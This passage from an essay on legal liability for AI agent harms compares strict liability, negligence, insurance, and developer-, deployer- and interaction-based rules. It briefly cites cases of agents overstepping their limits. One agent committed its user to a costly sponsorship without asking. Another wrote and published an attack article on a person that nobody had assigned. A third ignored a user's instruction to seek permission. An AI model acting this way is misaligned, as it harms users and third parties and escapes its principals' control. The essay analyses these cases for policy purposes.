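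The table compares this with other arrangements. Each figure is the expected cost to the party that decides whether to add the step.

| Arrangement | Cost without the step | Cost with the step | Does it add the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer strictly liable, with assets over 1,000 | 100 | 60 | Yes |
| Deployer strictly liable, with assets of 150 | 15 | 17.5 | No |
| Deployer with assets of 150, liable only if careless | 15 | 10 | Yes |
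| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer checks for the step | 100 | 60 | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer cannot check | 100 | 110 | No |
| Wealthy developer strictly liable and able to add the step | 100 | 60 | Yes |

Negligence works better than strict liability for the poor deployer here, because a deployer that adds the step owes victims nothing. But this depends on victims being able to prove carelessness. If they could do so less than two-thirds of the time, the deployer's expected cost without the step would fall below 10, and it would skip the step again. Negligence would also leave victims of a careful deployer with no compensation.

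Insurance solves both problems only if the law requires it and the insurer can check whether the deployer uses the confirmation step. The deployer would not buy full cover voluntarily, since it would spend at least 60 to avoid an expected loss of 15. If cover were compulsory, the insurer could charge a premium of 100 without the step or 50 with it, and the deployer would add the step. An insurer that could not check would charge 100 either way, so the deployer would have no reason to spend another 10 on the step, though victims would still receive the full 1,000. A deployer that could not afford the premium would have to close, which is desirable if its agent does society more harm than good.

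Making the developer liable works if it can add the confirmation step itself or make the deployer add it. The step saves 50 and costs 10, so the developer would pay up to 40 to check that deployers use it. If it could not check for that amount, it would have to charge more, refuse risky customers or accept the losses.

Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines liability for third parties that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding a service. It supports such liability only if ordinary penalties fail to deter serious wrongdoing and gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to intervene. Gatekeepers must also be able to prevent the wrongdoing reliably, even if the wrongdoer tries other providers, and the law must be able to make them detect it at reasonable cost. The issuer of the only credential for an order system is more likely to meet the reliability condition than a model host,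 because an attacker can often switch to another host.

In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006), Douglas Lichtman and Eric Posner argued that internet providers should be liable for malicious software. Its writers are often anonymous or unable to pay, while a provider can see traffic and cut off infected customers. A provider that does not pay for the harm passing through its network has too little reason to look for it. The Supreme Court took a different view in *Cox*, a copyright case, but the economic argument applies well to anonymous operators of agents.

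Lichtman and Posner recognised that a liable provider might drop customers who are worth more to others than they pay in fees. Suppose a developer is warned that an agent has a 10% chance of causing a victim to lose 1,000 unless it is suspended. Suspension would cost the developer 5 in fees and the agent's honest users 300. A liable developer would suspend the agent, giving up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 100, even though the users would lose three times the victim's expected gain. Making developers liable for harm but not for mistaken suspensions therefore encourages too many suspensions.

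### Developer first

Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, makes a good case for starting with the developer of the AI agent or system. The developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost of accidents across its customers through its prices. Because the system is complex and opaque, few others can find or fix its defects.

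He would not make developers pay for everything. If a doctor knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway, or someone ignores a clear warning not to replace their lawyer with ChatGPT, he would hold the user responsible. A user's responsibility should grow with their ability to understand the risk.

Herbosch proposes adjusting existing law rather than replacing it. US product liability is stricter about manufacturing faults than about design choices, and he would treat harm from poor training data like a manufacturing fault. When a victim can't prove that carelessness caused the harm, he suggests borrowing a rule from medical cases. For a harm of 1,000 that proper care would have had a 40% chance of preventing, the victim would receive 400. This would help victims like Z, though a court would still need evidence for the percentage.

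The case for making the developer pay is strongest when it also builds and runs the agent, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack. The case is weaker when other companies build on its model. If the developer pays for every wrongly cancelled sofa order, the deployer has less reason to cap cancellations and the shop has less reason to limit the agent's permissions. The developer could recover part of the cost from them, but only if they have the money.

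This is also a problem for the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on agreements to reimburse developers. Such an agreement gives a wealthy deployer a reason to take care, and the deployer may be better placed than the developer to do so. An agreement with a poor deployer shifts less of the developer's liability. In the numerical example, the deployer could reimburse only 150 of the 1,000, so the developer would still have good reason to pay for the confirmation step. A ban would protect small deployers from ruin, but it would be less useful where two large companies negotiated on equal terms.

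Developer liability would also change how open models reach the public. A company that gives away its weights earns nothing from most users, cannot charge them for the risk, and cannot cut them off. Strict liability might lead it to keep the weights private, and Hugging Face would then have had fewer models to choose from when hosted models refused its requests. Developers that courts cannot practically reach might release theirs anyway. But a complete exemption would ignore the harm a release can cause that its developer never pays for. Lior, in comments to Axios, suggests a more moderate approach in which frontier developers often bear primary responsibility, but companies that host and deploy models pay a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

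### Liability by type of interaction

Yao proposes dividing responsibility according to how the person and the AI system were working together when the harmful step occurred. A court would examine the log of instructions, tool calls and approvals, and could classify steps in the same incident differently.

| What the log shows | Closest existing rule | Who would mainly pay |
|---|---|---|
| The person controlled each step | Ordinary product liability | The person, unless the tool was defective or lacked a warning |
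| The person set a goal and the agent chose a harmful means | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the person knowingly approved the means |
| The person followed the AI's advice | Professional reliance on an expert | The developer if it hid the uncertainty, the professional if they skipped the checks |
| The agent pursued a goal that nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | The developer, without proof of carelessness |

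In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. Yao would hold the developer, tool provider or deployer responsible if the agent could commit Heyneman to a large payment without a spending limit or confirmation. Yao would also hold Heyneman partly responsible if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

The agent that wrote an article attacking Shambaugh is a harder case. Its operator had asked it to find bugs, submit code and blog about its work. It departed from that assignment when it wrote the article, which it published without review. Yao would ask how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the system required approval before publication.

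The framework also gives companies a practical standard. An agent should ask before any irreversible, expensive or legally significant act, show how certain it is, check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A court could verify most of this without studying how the model works internally. If Heyneman's agent had met the standard, it would have asked him about the sponsorship first, and he could have rejected it in the morning.

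This approach fits responsibility to the facts better than a rule under which the same party is always liable. But it may reward vague instructions. Someone who tells an agent to "get me into the class" exercises less control than someone who lists the permitted steps, and so looks more like a customer hiring a contractor. Yao would address this by reducing protection for people who knowingly give an agent broad freedom, but courts would have to decide what an ordinary user understood.

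Yao also often groups developers and deployers together, which leaves open how a model developer and a separate company that built the agent should divide liability. That is the main dispute in many supply chains. A cautious developer might respond by suspending customers whose agents do not ask for approval, even when their tasks are harmless.

Open models create a problem of evidence because the operator of a downloaded model may hold the only log and can delete it. Yao would let a court draw conclusions against whoever controlled the missing records, which helps if the victim has found that person but does little against an anonymous operator.

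### Deployer or user first

The deployer or end user chose to use the agent and benefits from it. The deployer decides which tools the agent has, and the user decides which accounts it can reach. They can also judge the risk of a particular task better than a developer with millions of customers. The victim often knows the user already, as Moffatt knew Air Canada, and can bring a claim without investigating the supply chain.

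This rule would also give developers less reason to withhold their models' weights. A business that builds an agent on a downloaded model would pay for the harm the agent causes, and the original developer would not have to supervise copies it cannot control. Deployers would have a reason to choose safer models and to ask developers for compensation in their contracts.

In practice, small deployers have little power to negotiate. The developer may cap its liability at a year's fees, leaving the deployer to pay for a fault that only the developer could correct. The developer then has too little reason to fix it, so the moral hazard is now the developer's. The deployer may also have too little money to compensate the victim, and too little to lose for taking care to be worthwhile, as the example with assets of 150 showed. Compulsory insurance would help, but the new exclusions suggest that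 some insurers do not yet want to price this risk.

The case for making individual users pay first is weaker. Alice had told her agent to ask permission, and she could not inspect its model. If people like her had to pay for identity theft at a cloud company, careful ones might stop using agents, while those with few assets would have little to lose. A business user has more control and can more easily buy insurance. But a liable shop might switch off its agent at every minor complaint. It would lose less by being cautious if it could easily pause a single function.

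These rules do not conflict when a developer runs an agent for its own purposes. A bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines "deployer" to include developers that use or operate an AI system. Under that definition, OpenAI would have been responsible for its test agents as both developer and deployer.

### Separate duties to stop and to pay

A law could also require whoever can stop the agent to act promptly on a clear warning, but make a different party pay for the damage, namely the one best placed to prevent the harm or insure against it. A hosting company could then shut down a harmful agent without accepting responsibility for how somebody else designed it.

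Courts sometimes order one party to stop a harm and make another pay for stopping it. In *Cartier*, internet providers had to block counterfeiters' websites, but the trade mark owners paid for the blocking. For agents, the company that stops one could later recover its reasonable costs from the party responsible for the harm. The victim should not have to pay in advance while an agent is still deleting records.

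The duty to stop would need a penalty, because a host that never pays for the harm has little reason to respond to warnings outside working hours. If it had to pay only for the extra loss caused by its delay, it would have a reason to act quickly without being liable for the whole incident. A developer that pays for the original harm would also need a reason not to leave every emergency to the host. It could remain liable for losses that continue after the warning, and recover from the host the share caused by the host's delay.

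Penalties for delay could again lead companies to cut off agents too readily. In the earlier example, a company would give up benefits worth 300 to other people to avoid an expected liability of 100. The law could protect a company that suspends an agent in good faith, but this would encourage even more suspensions unless the company also had to choose the narrowest available measure and restore service quickly after a mistake. Making the company liable for careless suspensions would address the problem more directly. But the company would then have to weigh the risk of suspending wrongly against the risk of waiting too long, and a small host might find that difficult in the few minutes available.

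If an agent runs on a downloaded model, the duty to stop it could fall on its operator, its hosting company or the issuer of its credentials, rather than on the original developer, which cannot stop it. Victims of an anonymous operator would still need compensation from someone else. Many countries compensate the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers from a fund that insurers pay into, and AI companies could finance a similar fund. But if each company's contribution depended only on its size, making its agent safer would not reduce what it pays, so the fund would give companies little reason to prevent harm.
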